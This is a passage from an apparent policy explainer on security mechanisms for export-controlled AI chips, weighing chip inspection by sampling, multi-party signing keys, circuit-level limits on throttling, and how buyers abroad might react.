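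A published design, like the one Petrie and colleagues want for their guard processor, would let buyers look for unwanted controls and known weaknesses. Buyers would still need evidence that the factory had followed it, which means opening some chips and examining their circuits. If every chip contained the same hidden circuit, one thorough examination could find it. If only one chip in a hundred had it, inspectors who examined 20 chips would have an 18 per cent chance of opening an altered one, and would need to examine about 300 for a 95 per cent chance. Each examination would probably destroy the chip, and an H100 has 80 billion transistors to check.

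Splitting the signing keys among several holders would make orders harder to forge. If each key has a 5 per cent chance of being stolen during a chip's life, requiring two of three keys for each order cuts the chance that a thief can forge an order from 5 per cent to 0.7 per cent, as long as the thefts are independent. But if Nvidia and the US government hold two of the three, a foreign buyer has no protection against Washington. If every order also needs a signature from the buyer's government, that government can protect a company that is breaking the rules by withholding its signature.

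Another safeguard is to build limits into the circuit on how much and for how long a chip can be slowed. A chip might accept orders to run at half speed for at most three days in any 30. Someone with a stolen key could then cut its output by no more than 5 per cent over a month, and the owner would not need anyone's permission to return it to full speed. These limits would suit an emergency like the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted three days. They would be almost useless against a forbidden training run, which would take about 95 days instead of 90. They would also do little to deter smuggling, because a chip that loses 5 per cent of its output is still worth buying. Regulators could allow longer orders with more signatures, but that would bring back the problem of who holds the keys.

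None of these safeguards helps if buyers go elsewhere. Nvidia warned that built-in controls would "fracture trust in U.S. technology", and Chinese authorities did discourage companies from buying the H20 after their inquiry. It is unclear how much fear of a kill switch motivated them, because Beijing also wanted companies to use Chinese chips. Buyers in other countries have fewer alternatives, because the bill would also cover AMD's advanced chips, and buying from a Chinese supplier would raise the same concerns about controls imposed by Beijing.

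The bill's original text also called for Commerce to recommend looser export rules for chips with approved security mechanisms, and envisaged larger and faster shipments to partner countries. In return, a buyer who can't otherwise get enough advanced chips might accept location checks. A throttle would be a bigger concession, because the buyer would have to plan for the possibility that someone else slows its data centre.
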